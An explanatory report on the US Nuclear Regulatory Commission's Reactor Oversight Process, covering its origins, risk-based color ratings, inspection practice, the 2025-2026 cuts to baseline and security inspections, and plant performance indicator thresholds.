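# The NRC Reactor Oversight Process and its graded response to inspection findings

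## What the Reactor Oversight Process is and why the NRC adopted it

The Reactor Oversight Process is how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, inspects and rates operating nuclear power plants. The NRC introduced it at all 103 of the country's commercial power reactors in April 2000 and still uses it, with the latest revisions dating from 2026. The licensee, the company licensed to operate a plant, is primarily responsible for safety. The NRC inspects a sample of the licensee's work, judges how much any shortcoming raises the risk of an accident, and responds according to a table it published in advance.

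### From inspection to response

The NRC rates each plant on two inputs, inspections and performance indicators. Resident inspectors, stationed full time at each plant, watch daily operation, and specialist inspectors from the agency's regional offices visit for set tasks. Every plant receives the same minimum, called the baseline inspection, however well it performs. The licensee counts certain events and conditions, such as unplanned shutdowns, and reports the figures each quarter as performance indicators. The agency uses one color scale for both inputs, given in NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016): Green for very low safety significance (or, for an indicator, expected performance), White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high.

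Suppose an inspector discovers a wrong part in an emergency diesel generator that would have stopped the engine soon after it started. The NRC first asks whether the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented that failure. If so, the wrong part is a performance deficiency. The NRC then decides whether the deficiency is "more than minor". The licensee simply has to correct a minor deficiency. A deficiency that is more than minor becomes a finding, which the inspectors document and pass to the significance determination process, where the NRC estimates how much the deficiency raised the risk and assigns a color.

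An indicator changes color when its value crosses a fixed threshold. *Reactor Oversight Process* (Lochbaum, 2016) reports that a fourth unplanned scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) in the second quarter of 2016 moved the indicator for Unit 2 at the Salem plant in New Jersey from Green to White. David Lochbaum followed the NRC for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticized the agency, and attended NRC meetings through most of the history described below.

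Every quarter the NRC enters the colors in the Action Matrix, a table with five columns. A plant with only Green results is in Column 1 and receives only the baseline inspection. Worse colors, or more of them, move the plant to a higher column, where the NRC adds supplemental inspections into the causes, then meetings with more senior managers, and in Column 5 an order to modify, suspend or revoke the license. The agency used to treat fines as its main signal of concern. Since 2000, according to NRC's *Reactor Oversight* (2000), it has generally reserved them for offenses such as punishing workers who raise safety concerns or willfully misreporting required information.

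### How a reactor accident unfolds

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor needs cooling even when it is off, and most of what can go wrong follows from that need. An accident starts with an upset, which the NRC calls an initiating event: the turbine trips, the pumps that feed water to the plant stop, or power from the grid is lost. Safety systems then inject water, carry heat away and supply emergency power. The upset can be expensive even when these systems work, but if they fail, the fuel overheats and core damage begins. To escape, radioactive material must still get through three barriers: the sealed metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel with its piping, and the concrete containment building. If it gets through all three, only the emergency plan is left to protect people nearby.

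The NRC staff derived the first part of its rating scheme by asking what has to go right at each step of this sequence. The answers became four of the seven cornerstones, the areas in which the agency assesses every plant. Initiating events covers how often upsets occur. Mitigating systems covers whether the safety equipment is available and reliable. Barrier integrity covers the tubes, the vessel and piping, and the containment. Emergency preparedness covers the licensee's ability to carry out its plan, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency is responsible for the off-site part.

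The other three cornerstones have little to do with the accident sequence. Public and occupational radiation safety concern the small releases and worker doses of routine operation, and security concerns sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the agency moved its security assessments into a separate process after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep sensitive details from the public. It later found that the separation made it harder to assess a plant as a whole, and it returned security to the common Action Matrix in July 2012.

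Plant staff who make frequent errors, leave known problems unrepaired, or fear to report them can cause trouble in any cornerstone. The NRC therefore calls human performance, problem identification and resolution, and willingness to raise safety concerns cross-cutting areas. It gave them no colors of their own because the designers reasoned that a plant with a poor climate for raising concerns would go on having problems until an indicator crossed its threshold or an inspector noticed. That may well be true, but it means the NRC assigns a color only after the poor culture has already caused some damage.

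### Core damage frequency in one small calculation

The NRC needs a common unit to compare a bad diesel generator with a leaking valve, and it takes one from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA models a plant by combining the frequencies of upsets with the failure rates of equipment and people. Its basic tool is the event tree, which starts from one upset and branches at each point where a safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the upset's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence of events.

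This example uses invented round figures. A plant loses grid power once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. The emergency diesels then fail to supply power in 0.5% of cases. If they fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. If the fuel overheats, the containment fails early in 5% of cases.

| Outcome after the loss of grid power | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
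| Diesels run | 0.02 × 0.995 | 0.0199 |
| Diesels fail, crew restores power in time | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Core damage, containment holds | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 0.0000095 |
| Core damage, containment fails early | 0.02 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.0000005 |

The last two rows add up to 0.00001, or one core damage accident in 100,000 years of operation. This is the tree's contribution to the core damage frequency (CDF). A real PRA sums many such trees. The last row alone, one accident in two million years, is the tree's contribution to the large early release frequency (LERF), the estimated yearly frequency of accidents that release large amounts of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected.

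If one of the diesels has the wrong part installed, only one healthy engine is left, and the chance of having no emergency power is assumed to rise from 0.005 to 0.05. The frequency of core damage from this upset becomes 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, an increase (ΔCDF) of 0.00009. That figure assumes the part was in place all year. If the licensee found it after five weeks, about a tenth of a year, the increase averaged over the year is only about 0.000009. The NRC's color boundaries are a factor of ten apart on this scale, and in this example the shorter duration alone makes the finding White instead of Yellow.

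The NRC uses CDF and LERF as surrogates for its safety goals, which concern harm to people's health. The staff took the scale from Regulatory Guide 1.174, an existing NRC guide for deciding how much extra risk a licensee may add when it asks to change its plant's licensing basis. They argued that leaving a deficiency uncorrected amounts to accepting the same sort of risk increase without an application.

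### What the process replaced

In the 1970s, the NRC gave plants letter grades twice a year, from A to C, with C meaning acceptable performance. Lochbaum points out that Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had B's before its 1979 accident. One lesson the agency drew from the accident was that every licensee should face a regular, intensive and open review, so it set up the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). Every 12 to 24 months, regional and headquarters staff wrote a report on each plant and rated it from 1 to 3 in several areas, with 3 still meaning acceptable. By the end of the program, four areas remained: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support.

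A poor SALP score did not commit the NRC to any particular response. The agency's senior managers decided what to do. From the late 1980s they met twice a year to discuss the weaker plants and put the worst on a "Watch List". A listed plant usually faced a meeting with the NRC's commissioners and a shutdown of one to two years for repairs, which the NRC estimates may have cost $250 million to $500 million in the money of the time. Listing also drew attention from Wall Street. Yet the managers had no fixed criteria for listing a plant. The administrators of the NRC's regional offices could veto the group's decisions, and similar plants could be treated very differently in different regions. The agency concedes that the results did not always fit the plant's data.

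In early 1997 the NRC's watch list held 14 reactors, the most in about ten years, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Growing Nuclear Safety Problems Expand NRC's Watch List* (1997). Industry and public-interest groups had both long called the NRC's enforcement subjective, as GAO, the audit office of Congress, told legislators in *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach* (1999). GAO itself criticized the NRC as too lenient. GAO (1987) had found that the agency ordered a few plants to shut down but let others with similar problems keep running. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1997), GAO reported that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants because it trusted in redundant design and relied heavily on operators' assurances of changes.

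The best evidence on the Watch List comes from a study that the Commission prompted in 1996 and the consultants Arthur Andersen carried out. The NRC (1997) told its commissioners that the senior managers' meeting had identified most of the poor performers, and that most of the NRC managers and utility executives whom the consultants interviewed thought the listed plants belonged there. But the consultants also found ten plants that had never been listed despite having performance data similar to those of listed plants, according to extracts from GAO's report in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Effects of Nuclear Non-Regulation; Including Fire Protection* (2013). So the managers seem to have been right about most of the plants they named, though the people who said so had a stake in the matter, and to have passed over a fair number of others. That inconsistency was unfair to utilities and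 a more serious problem for people living near the ten plants.

Safety problems found late also took a long time to fix. By Lochbaum's count, more than three dozen reactors were shut down for over a year during the SALP era while their owners fixed them, and the Dresden plant in Illinois stayed on the Watch List for nearly eight of SALP's last ten years.

### Two designs in 1998

In March 1998, the NRC staff proposed a replacement that was still centered on inspection. Each inspection finding would receive a score for safety significance, and the staff would total the scores in each area of performance. A total above a set threshold would lead to action under a decision model. Lochbaum, whom one of the regional offices had invited to comment, mocked the proposed ratings of Green, Yellow and Red as the old 1, 2 and 3 with new labels. The commissioners had more technical objections. They disliked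 the numerical scoring, the colors, and the way enforcement seemed to drive the assessment, and they told the staff to consider fairness between plants that receive different amounts of inspection. Under any scheme based on totals, a plant that receives more inspection will tend to collect more points.

Meanwhile, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had drafted a white paper that proposed judging plants by results instead: whether the barriers were intact, upsets were rare, and the safety systems worked. Objective indicators would measure these results, and thresholds on each indicator would divide performance into three bands. In the best band the utility would manage its own corrections, in the middle band the regulator would respond, and the lowest band would count as unacceptable. Such a scheme does not depend on how many hours inspectors spend on site, but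 it misses anything that no indicator covers.

At a four-day public workshop in the autumn of 1998, the NRC, the industry and members of the public agreed on the general philosophy, and three staff groups worked out the details. Travers (1999), the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the result to the Commission in January in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*. The paper describes a test of the industry's idea, in which the staff ran the proposed indicators on plants that the agency had earlier judged to be poor, declining, average or superior. The indicators generally distinguished the poor plants from the superior ones but did less well with those in between. Some plants had been rated poor because of design faults and other problems that no valid indicator captured. The test provides only modest validation, because it measures agreement with the NRC's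 old judgments, which were themselves under attack. Because the indicators missed some problems, the staff kept both indicators and inspection. They adopted the bands and thresholds, and set up the baseline inspection to cover what the indicators miss and to check that the licensees' figures are accurate.

The new process gives each finding its own color and no longer totals them, so many Green findings do not add up to a more serious color. Travers flagged this as a policy question, and the Commission settled it in June 1999. It told the staff to stop studying ways to analyze the combined risk of many small problems, and instead to make sure that the process could deal with the breakdown of a whole program, such as the one a plant uses to correct its faults. The decision removed the bias against heavily inspected plants, but it also left the process with no direct way to identify a plant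 that does many small things badly. This matters because small failures can combine in an accident.

Counting indicators and findings together in one table makes sense only if a White indicator and a White finding are equivalent, a requirement that neither of the original designs had. The staff made it a defining principle that crossing an indicator threshold and crossing an inspection threshold have the same meaning for safety and lead to the same level of NRC involvement.

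Where PRA models apply, ΔCDF is the common measure for indicators and findings. For an indicator such as the rate of scrams, the staff varied the matching parameter in a set of PRA models until the core damage frequency had risen by a fixed amount, and set the more serious thresholds at those values. For a finding, analysts estimate the increase from the equipment affected and the time it was out of service, as with the diesel above. A scram rate describes how the plant is running, but a finding can concern a problem that has ended, such as the wrong part that was in place for five weeks. To compare the two, the NRC assumes that the part points to an underlying weakness that would produce similar lapses at the same rate if nobody corrected it.

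The staff set other thresholds without calculating risk. They based those for radioactivity in the cooling water on limits in the plants' licenses, and those for security equipment on the professional judgment of NRC and industry representatives. In these areas, the NRC has decided to respond equally strongly to results of the same color, but nobody has calculated that the risks are equal.

### The pilot and the start

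The Commission approved a six-month trial, which ran from May 30 to November 27, 1999, and covered 13 reactors at two locations in each of the four NRC regions: Salem/Hope Creek and FitzPatrick; Shearon Harris and Sequoyah; Prairie Island and Quad Cities; and Fort Calhoun and Cooper. The NRC was already dismantling its old oversight system. It had suspended SALP in 1998, and *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records the Commission's decision in April 1999 to end both the Watch List and the agency's formal recognition of superior plants.

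During the trial the staff held weekly calls with regional managers and public meetings near the pilot plants. An evaluation panel with members from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the pilot plants' management, the state of Illinois and the NRC then assessed whether the process was ready. Lochbaum liked the proposed design but warned senators that the old process had also looked good on paper and that the new one's success would depend on its implementation (*Statement of David Lochbaum, Union of Concerned Scientists*). In February 2000 the staff concluded that the process would be ready in April if they resolved the remaining issues (NRC, 2000). The Commission agreed on March 28, and the process began at all plants on April 2, though some NRC documents give April 1. The staff treated the first year as an extended trial.

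Sixteen years later, Lochbaum compared the new process's record with SALP's. Nearly two reactors a year had gone into safety shutdowns lasting longer than twelve months under SALP, compared with two in total under the new process. He saw two possible explanations. The NRC might have become less willing to force a plant to stop, or clearer expectations and quarterly ratings might have led owners to fix problems before they piled up. He leaned toward the second explanation and called the process far superior to its predecessors. The number of shutdowns is not enough to show which explanation is right, partly because the plants were already improving. In the year the process began, the NRC noted that automatic shutdowns, significant safety problems and equipment-related outages had all been falling since the late 1980s and early 1990s.

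## Inspecting the plant: the work of resident and regional inspectors

The NRC stations two resident inspectors at each site with one or two reactors and three at each site with three. Under NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, at least one inspector should be on site every working day. When the residents are away, the regional office must arrange cover so that the site does not go more than three working days in a row without an inspector. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site on nights, weekends and holidays, at times the licensee cannot easily predict. A resident may stay at one site for at most ten years and can normally return only after four years of other assignments. Before a resident returns, the regional administrator must first consider whether they would still be objective.

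Resident inspectors have to know the state of the plant from day to day. They tour the buildings, read the control room logs, and keep track of which equipment has failed, what maintenance is under way and how the two together affect the risk. The NRC does not count this time, or the time inspectors spend preparing and writing reports, as direct inspection. The inspection hours given below therefore understate how much time NRC staff spend at a plant.

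The NRC uses baseline inspections to look for signs of poor performance and supplemental inspections to look for root causes. Inspectors write up only negative results because the agency has no objective criteria for judging good ones, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). A report without findings means only that the inspectors saw nothing serious enough to document in the items they sampled.

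### How inspectors choose what to look at

The NRC divides each cornerstone into inspectable areas, such as fire protection or the control of radioactive releases, and writes procedures to cover them. Each procedure sets how often inspectors must carry it out and how many samples they need. A sample is one item they examine, such as a safety system or a repair job.

Inspectors see only a small part of what happens at a plant, so the NRC tells them to choose a "smart" sample from the equipment and work that could do the most harm. The agency reasons that a licensee's processes are effective if they deal properly with the most important items. This approach directs limited inspection time to the largest risks, provided the inspectors know where those risks are. Unlike a random sample, it does not let them estimate how common faults are across the site, and it leaves open whether the licensee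 is as careful with everything else.

To rank the risks, inspectors consult the licensee's PRA, the NRC's own model of the plant and the risk analysts in the regional office. The NRC warns them that these rankings do not fully reflect the importance of passive components, which have no moving parts, and may provide little information about external hazards such as earthquakes. Inspectors therefore also have to use their own judgment.

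The sample numbers are somewhat flexible. If the only available items carry almost no risk, inspectors may do fewer than the minimum. If a high-risk job comes up after they have completed a procedure, they should inspect it anyway. Managers can move effort between procedures within a cornerstone when performance there seems to be declining, but they cannot move it to another cornerstone, so pump problems do not reduce the hours reserved for emergency planning.

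### Following one equipment alignment sample

Resident inspectors carry out the equipment alignment procedure throughout the year. They walk along a safety system and check that its valves, switches and power supplies are set so that the system would work when needed. The following case is invented, but the inspectors in it choose their sample according to the NRC's planning guidance.

Suppose a plant has two emergency feedwater pumps, A and B, either of which can supply enough cooling water. The licensee takes pump A out of service for maintenance. The residents see this in the work schedule and decide to inspect pump B, because the plant now depends on it. They could use either the procedure for equipment alignment or the one for testing and maintenance of important equipment. They have nearly finished the quarter's testing samples but have done only one alignment sample since the planning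 cycle began, so they choose alignment.

An inspector uses the licensee's drawings and operating procedure to follow the piping of pump B from its water tank. A valve that should be open is shut. The inspector tells the control room, and the operators open the valve. The pump is now usable, but the inspector has found what the NRC calls an issue of concern, a possible problem that needs more facts and then a formal judgment. The inspector must find out how long the valve was shut and whether the operators could have opened it in time during an accident, because both affect the risk. The inspector must also find out why it was shut. A worker may have skipped a step after the last test, or the written procedure may have been wrong.

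The NRC then screens the issue and does not track it further if it is minor. Inspectors may still come across it later when they review whether the licensee has noticed a pattern in its own records.

### Regional specialists

Regional inspectors cover subjects that need special training, including emergency preparedness, radiation protection, security and the testing of reactor operators. The regional offices schedule visits over the next 24 months, while residents may plan only a few months ahead because their work depends on what the plant is doing. Before a visit, regional inspectors ask the senior resident about conditions at the plant and read every open allegation in the area they will inspect. The NRC added the second step in 2008, after reviewing how security officers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became inattentive on duty in 2007.

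Some regional inspections need a team. An engineering team looks for hidden design errors and checks whether the licensee maintains important equipment as its design requires. A problem-resolution team examines the corrective action program, in which the licensee records its faults, ranks them and tracks the repairs. The NRC relies heavily on that program. It can close a low-level violation once the licensee has entered it there, partly because it trusts the licensee to fix the problem. Residents also examine the program. They review trends twice a year and follow at least seven selected problems a year in more depth, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a presentation by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy.

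### When an event brings more inspectors

Resident inspectors are usually the first to look into an unplanned event. On October 28, 2025, for example, Unit 2 at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania scrammed when its main generator tripped, and it returned to full power a week later, according to the NRC's quarterly inspection report. After a scram like this, inspectors check whether any safety equipment failed or the operators made errors, and if neither happened, the baseline review is enough.

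After a more significant event, the NRC can send a reactive inspection, which may be a special inspection, a larger augmented inspection team or, for the most serious events, an incident investigation team. Managers compare the event with a list of criteria and estimate its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event, once it had happened, would lead to core damage given what was broken at the time.

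The invented plant in the previous section shows how conditional core damage probability differs from core damage frequency. If the grid fails while one diesel has the wrong part, the chance of having no emergency power is 0.05, and the chance that the crew then fails to restore power in time is 0.1. The conditional probability is therefore 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or one in 200. It doesn't depend on how often the grid fails, because it assumes the grid has already failed. The NRC tells its staff not to rely on such a figure without understanding the assumptions behind it.

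The NRC does not consider whether the licensee caused the event when deciding whether to send a team, since a storm can reveal as much about a plant's defenses as a mistake can. If the team finds performance deficiencies, the NRC judges their significance as it would those from a routine inspection.

### Fewer samples, then fewer inspections

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, Congress required the NRC to report specific improvements to its oversight and inspection programs. In Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, President Trump directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks.

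The staff made the first change on July 1, 2025. Each procedure gives a range for the number of samples, and inspectors had normally aimed for the nominal number, an average between the minimum and the maximum. The staff deleted this guidance from NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2025), and inspectors now normally stop at the minimum. They can still do more, for instance when an activity is especially risky or the licensee is performing poorly. The staff had described the change in June in SECY-25-0045, a paper to the Commission that also proposed cutting the largest engineering team from seven people to six and lengthening the interval between cybersecurity inspections from two years to three. The Commission approved the paper in January 2026.

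For the second change, the staff had planned to create better performance indicators and then cut the inspections that these made unnecessary. Industry representatives replied that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed, and the staff dropped the new indicators. The staff proposed the inspection cuts without them in February 2026, in SECY-26-0014, NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), and called the proposal the most substantial change since the process began.

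The hours in the table are yearly averages for a site with two pressurized water reactors, the more common US design. The "before" column is based on the nominal number of samples, so the reductions include hours the NRC had already cut by moving to the minimum number.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 56% |
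| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 48% |
| Indicator review, problem resolution and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 38% |

The percentages are calculated from the hours. The staff's table gives 36% for radiation protection, which does not match the table's figures, and 49% for the last group. Elsewhere the staff put the old total at 2,012 hours. The total was about 2,165 in 2000, so the NRC had cut the program by only 7% in its first 25 years.

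Fire protection inspections show the combined effect of the two changes. The old range was 16 to 24 samples, so inspectors would have aimed for about 20. The move to minimum samples lowered that target to 16, and the staff then proposed a new range of 12 to 20, which would lower it to 12. The staff still kept the inspection because fires contribute significantly to core damage frequency.

In other areas the staff removed whole procedures and moved their most important parts into other inspections. Flood protection, for instance, became part of the weather and equipment alignment inspections. The staff did the same with the procedures for heat exchangers, maintenance effectiveness, plant modifications and performance indicator verification. They also proposed to inspect emergency preparedness every two years, where several parts had been annual. Four radiation procedures would replace the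 existing seven, and inspectors can complete one of the four remotely.

Residents spend a net 232 fewer hours a year on their own inspections, and the staff want them to use the time for work that regional inspectors used to do. The staff expect residents to contribute 40 to 80 hours a year to engineering inspections and about 60 to other subjects, such as security and emergency preparedness. Residents would also fill in when a plant needs more than the baseline inspections. This keeps inspectors at the plant, but it means generalists would do some of the work of specialists.

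### What the Commission changed, and the true size of the cut

The staff had proposed ending the routine problem-resolution team inspection, which took place every two years. They had reviewed ten years of results, in which inspectors using the problem-resolution procedure made 972 findings, more than under any other procedure. Only 12 were White, and none of those came from the team inspections. The residents' daily work and the detailed reviews of selected problems had proved more likely to uncover serious deficiencies. The staff wanted to fold the team's work into those reviews and send a team only where they had reason for concern.

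The figures support the claim that the team was a poor way to find individual White problems. They are weaker evidence about how well it served its main purpose, which was to judge whether the licensee's whole system for correcting problems worked. An ineffective system might produce many Green findings, which the NRC does not add up, but no White ones for years.

On March 25, 2026, the Commission accepted most of the staff's plan but kept the problem-resolution team. The team will visit every three years, with two members instead of four, and look only at the corrective action program. The Commission cut engineering inspection hours more than the staff had proposed. Under the old program, a plant received one comprehensive team inspection of 490 hours and three focused ones of 210 hours each over four years, an average of 280 hours a year. The staff had proposed a single inspection of 175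 hours every year. The Commission approved the 175 hours but spread them over three years.

The day after the vote, NRC (2026) still announced the staff's original estimate of a 38% reduction, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* repeated it. That figure does not reflect the Commission's changes. According to Obadina and Siwy, the restored problem-resolution team adds about 35 hours a year to the proposal, and the less frequent engineering inspection removes about 117. The total then falls from 1,245 hours to about 1,163, which is 42% below the old program. The security program that the NRC finally adopted takes 12 hours more than the staff had assumed, which brings the total to about 1,175, still about 42% below the old program.

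Engineering inspections show the change most clearly, with the average falling from 280 hours a year to about 58. The staff had described the old inspections as highly effective at meeting their safety aims, but objected to their cost, large teams and repeated coverage of the same subjects.

### The evidence behind the cuts

The staff argued that plants had become much safer since 2000 while inspection hours had barely changed. They relied most on accident sequence precursors, which are events or equipment failures that could have been steps toward core damage. The NRC has used fairly stable criteria to identify these precursors, and their yearly number has fallen by about 60% in 25 years. Scrams since 2020 have run at roughly half the rate of the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. Greater-than-Green findings have averaged about 70% fewer a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014,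 and indicators worse than Green about 86% fewer. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted over the period, but the staff got essentially the same results per reactor.

Some of these declines have causes other than better performance. NRC staff attribute some of the fall in greater-than-Green findings to revised deterministic thresholds in security, and much of it to plant modifications that have made the same equipment failure less dangerous. An extra pump, for example, makes a plant safer even if its workers make as many mistakes as before.

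The staff gave Green findings less weight because their number depends partly on how inspectors apply the more-than-minor test. The number of problems that became apparent through their effects on the plant fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years. The number that NRC inspectors identified fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020 and then rose again. The NRC had trained inspectors in 2015 to apply the test more consistently, and the COVID-19 pandemic restricted inspections in 2020.

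There is good evidence that the fleet has improved, but it gives weaker support for cutting inspections by two-fifths, because all of the improvement took place under something close to the old level of inspection. If inspections contributed to the improvement, some of it could fade if inspections are cut. The staff acknowledge that they cannot calculate how many inspection hours the NRC needs.

The NRC will also find it hard to detect such a decline by counting findings. Fewer inspections will probably yield fewer findings, and the Commission approved a narrower more-than-minor test at the same time, so the number could fall even if the plants got worse. Scrams are a better guide, since a reactor shuts down whether or not an inspector is there. Precursors are a better guide than findings but a worse one than scrams, because some are failed components that someone has to discover.

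The staff acknowledged several drawbacks to the changes. Without large teams and close study of the plant's design, inspectors may miss hidden faults. With less inspection, they could also be slower to notice early signs of declining performance. Giving inspectors more freedom to choose samples may make inspections less consistent across sites and regions, and smaller teams offer fewer chances to learn from experienced colleagues. The staff judged these drawbacks acceptable because the NRC would keep at least two residents at every plant and continue to cover every inspectable area. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's high level of safety.

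### Security drills and who runs them

The staff proposed the security cuts separately, in SECY-26-0015, NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Eleven procedures had taken an average of 287 hours a year. The staff replaced eight of them with two. NRC's *Security Operations* (2026) budgets 16 to 24 hours a year for the first, in which residents observe daily security operations and the condition of equipment. In the second, regional specialists sample subjects such as access control, training and fitness for duty.

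The most disputed change is to force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach and disable vital equipment while the plant's guards defend it. The NRC has run them since 1991 and increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three after the September 11 attacks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A 2005 law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include such exercises at least every three years. The exercises must simulate as closely as practicable the design basis threat, which is the attack a plant must be able to withstand. The law also requires the Commission to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

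The NRC used to run two exercises on each visit. In January 2026 it replaced one of them with closer observation of a drill that the licensee runs. A month later the staff proposed going back to two NRC exercises on one visit, arguing that a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack. Some in the industry called the proposal a step backward because it would increase oversight.

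The staff also proposed to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. An ineffective rating had counted as a Green finding. The staff said that pauses and simulated weapons can distort a result, and that the ratings had led to disputes over winning and losing. Under the new approach, the licensee still has to correct the weaknesses that an exercise exposes, but a failed defense is no longer a finding in itself. A licensee can also write the scenario, using targets, attack routes and attacker capabilities that the NRC selects, but the NRC must approve the scenario.

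The staff also planned to use a scoring system, drafted by the industry, to limit how many capabilities the attackers could have in one exercise. They planned to stop live testing of a few tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through narrow openings in the security boundary. They recognized that these steps might give the impression that exercises no longer test the full threat.

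On April 2, 2026, the Commission approved the new treatment of results and the licensees' role in writing scenarios. It rejected the second NRC exercise and kept the observation of a licensee's own drill. It also went well beyond the staff's proposal by deciding that, after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running exercises and will observe a single one that the licensee conducts. The staff must give the Commission a transition plan by June 2028. Licensees will also have to prepare for the NRC to stop providing laser equipment and mock attackers.

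The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that the NRC was ending independent inspections that Congress had required after September 11. According to the group's *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, NRC managers once ended an earlier version of the program and had to reinstate it when dissenting employees told the press. The Nuclear Energy Institute then suggested that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched.

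In publicly defending the changes, the NRC stressed that it keeps the authority to review and approve scenarios. That reasonably answers the concern that a licensee could write itself an easy test, but it does not settle who will choose, train and direct the attackers once the licensee runs the exercise. A licensee has an interest in a weak attacking force, so the NRC's transition plan will need to explain how observers can prevent or detect one.

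Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) mistakenly gave 287 hours as the time for force-on-force inspections. That figure was for the whole security baseline, of which force-on-force inspections took 131 hours. Under NRC's *Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they now take 60 of 161 hours. The total is 176 hours if it includes the security share of problem resolution and event follow-up.

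### In force since July 2026

The NRC was still adjusting the revised program shortly before and after it took effect on July 1, 2026. In May, NRC (2026) added two samples of plant modifications to the procedure for checking whether degraded equipment can still do its job. On September 1, NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) reset the hours for the problem-resolution team to fit a one-week inspection. A week's work by only two inspectors probably comes to less than the 105 to 121 hours the NRC had first budgeted, which would make the overall cut slightly larger.

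For the new engineering inspection, NRC (2026) tells inspectors to choose what to inspect based on risk, operating experience, recent engineering work and the licensee's performance. They can use the older, more detailed procedures but must scale the work down to fit the new hours.

The staff aim to finish an assessment of the revised program in December 2028. The Commission canceled a review of the old engineering inspections that was due after January 1, 2027, and ordered a review of the new engineering inspection 24 months after it starts. Because the new inspection takes place once every three years, some plants may not have had their first by then. The Commission has authorized the staff to increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly, but it set no numerical threshold.

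## Performance indicators reported by the plants

Inspectors sample a plant's activities, while performance indicators cover every quarter in full but rely on the licensee's own counts. Licensees have submitted this data voluntarily under the terms of the NRC's *Voluntary Submission of Performance Indicator Data* (2000), and it is due within 21 days of the end of each quarter. The NRC first allowed 14 days but extended the deadline after the pilot so that licensees could check their data. The Nuclear Energy Institute and the NRC wrote the counting rules together in a guideline called NEI 99-02. Its eighth revision applies to data from January 1, 2025, according to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*.

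The NRC lists 17 indicators, five of which apply the same index to different safety systems. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024). The plant pages in the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Indicators* show the same thresholds for scrams, safety systems and barriers. Critical hours are the hours in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
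|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours | above 3 | above 6 | above 25 |
| | Unplanned scrams with complications, past year | above 1 | – | – |
| | Unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power, per 7,000 critical hours | above 6 | – | – |
| Mitigating systems | Safety system functional failures, past year | above 5 (pressurized water reactors) or 6 (boiling water reactors) | – | – |
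| | Mitigating System Performance Index for each of five systems, past three years | above 10⁻⁶ | above 10⁻⁵ | above 10⁻⁴ |
| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity in the reactor coolant, as a share of the license limit | above 50% | above 100% | – |
| | Coolant leakage, as a share of the license limit | above 50% | above 100% | – |
| Emergency preparedness | Correct and timely decisions in drills and real events, past two years | below 90% | below 70% | – |
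| | Key emergency staff who took part in a drill or real event, past two years | below 80% | below 60% | – |
| | Losses of an emergency facility or equipment for over 168 hours with no substitute, past quarter | 1 or more | 3 or more | – |
| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in controlling high-radiation areas, and unintended doses, past year | above 2 | above 5 | – |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose levels, past year | above 1 | above 3 | – |
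| Security | One indicator, which the Commission keeps secret | – | – | – |

Only the scram rate and the Mitigating System Performance Index can turn Red. The staff could not link power changes, functional failures or complicated scrams directly to risk, so those indicators go no higher than White. The barrier indicators go no higher than Yellow because a plant that exceeds the license limit must soon shut down regardless of the indicator. For emergency preparedness and radiation, the staff saw no risk basis for shutting down a plant at a given score.

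### How the NRC chose the thresholds

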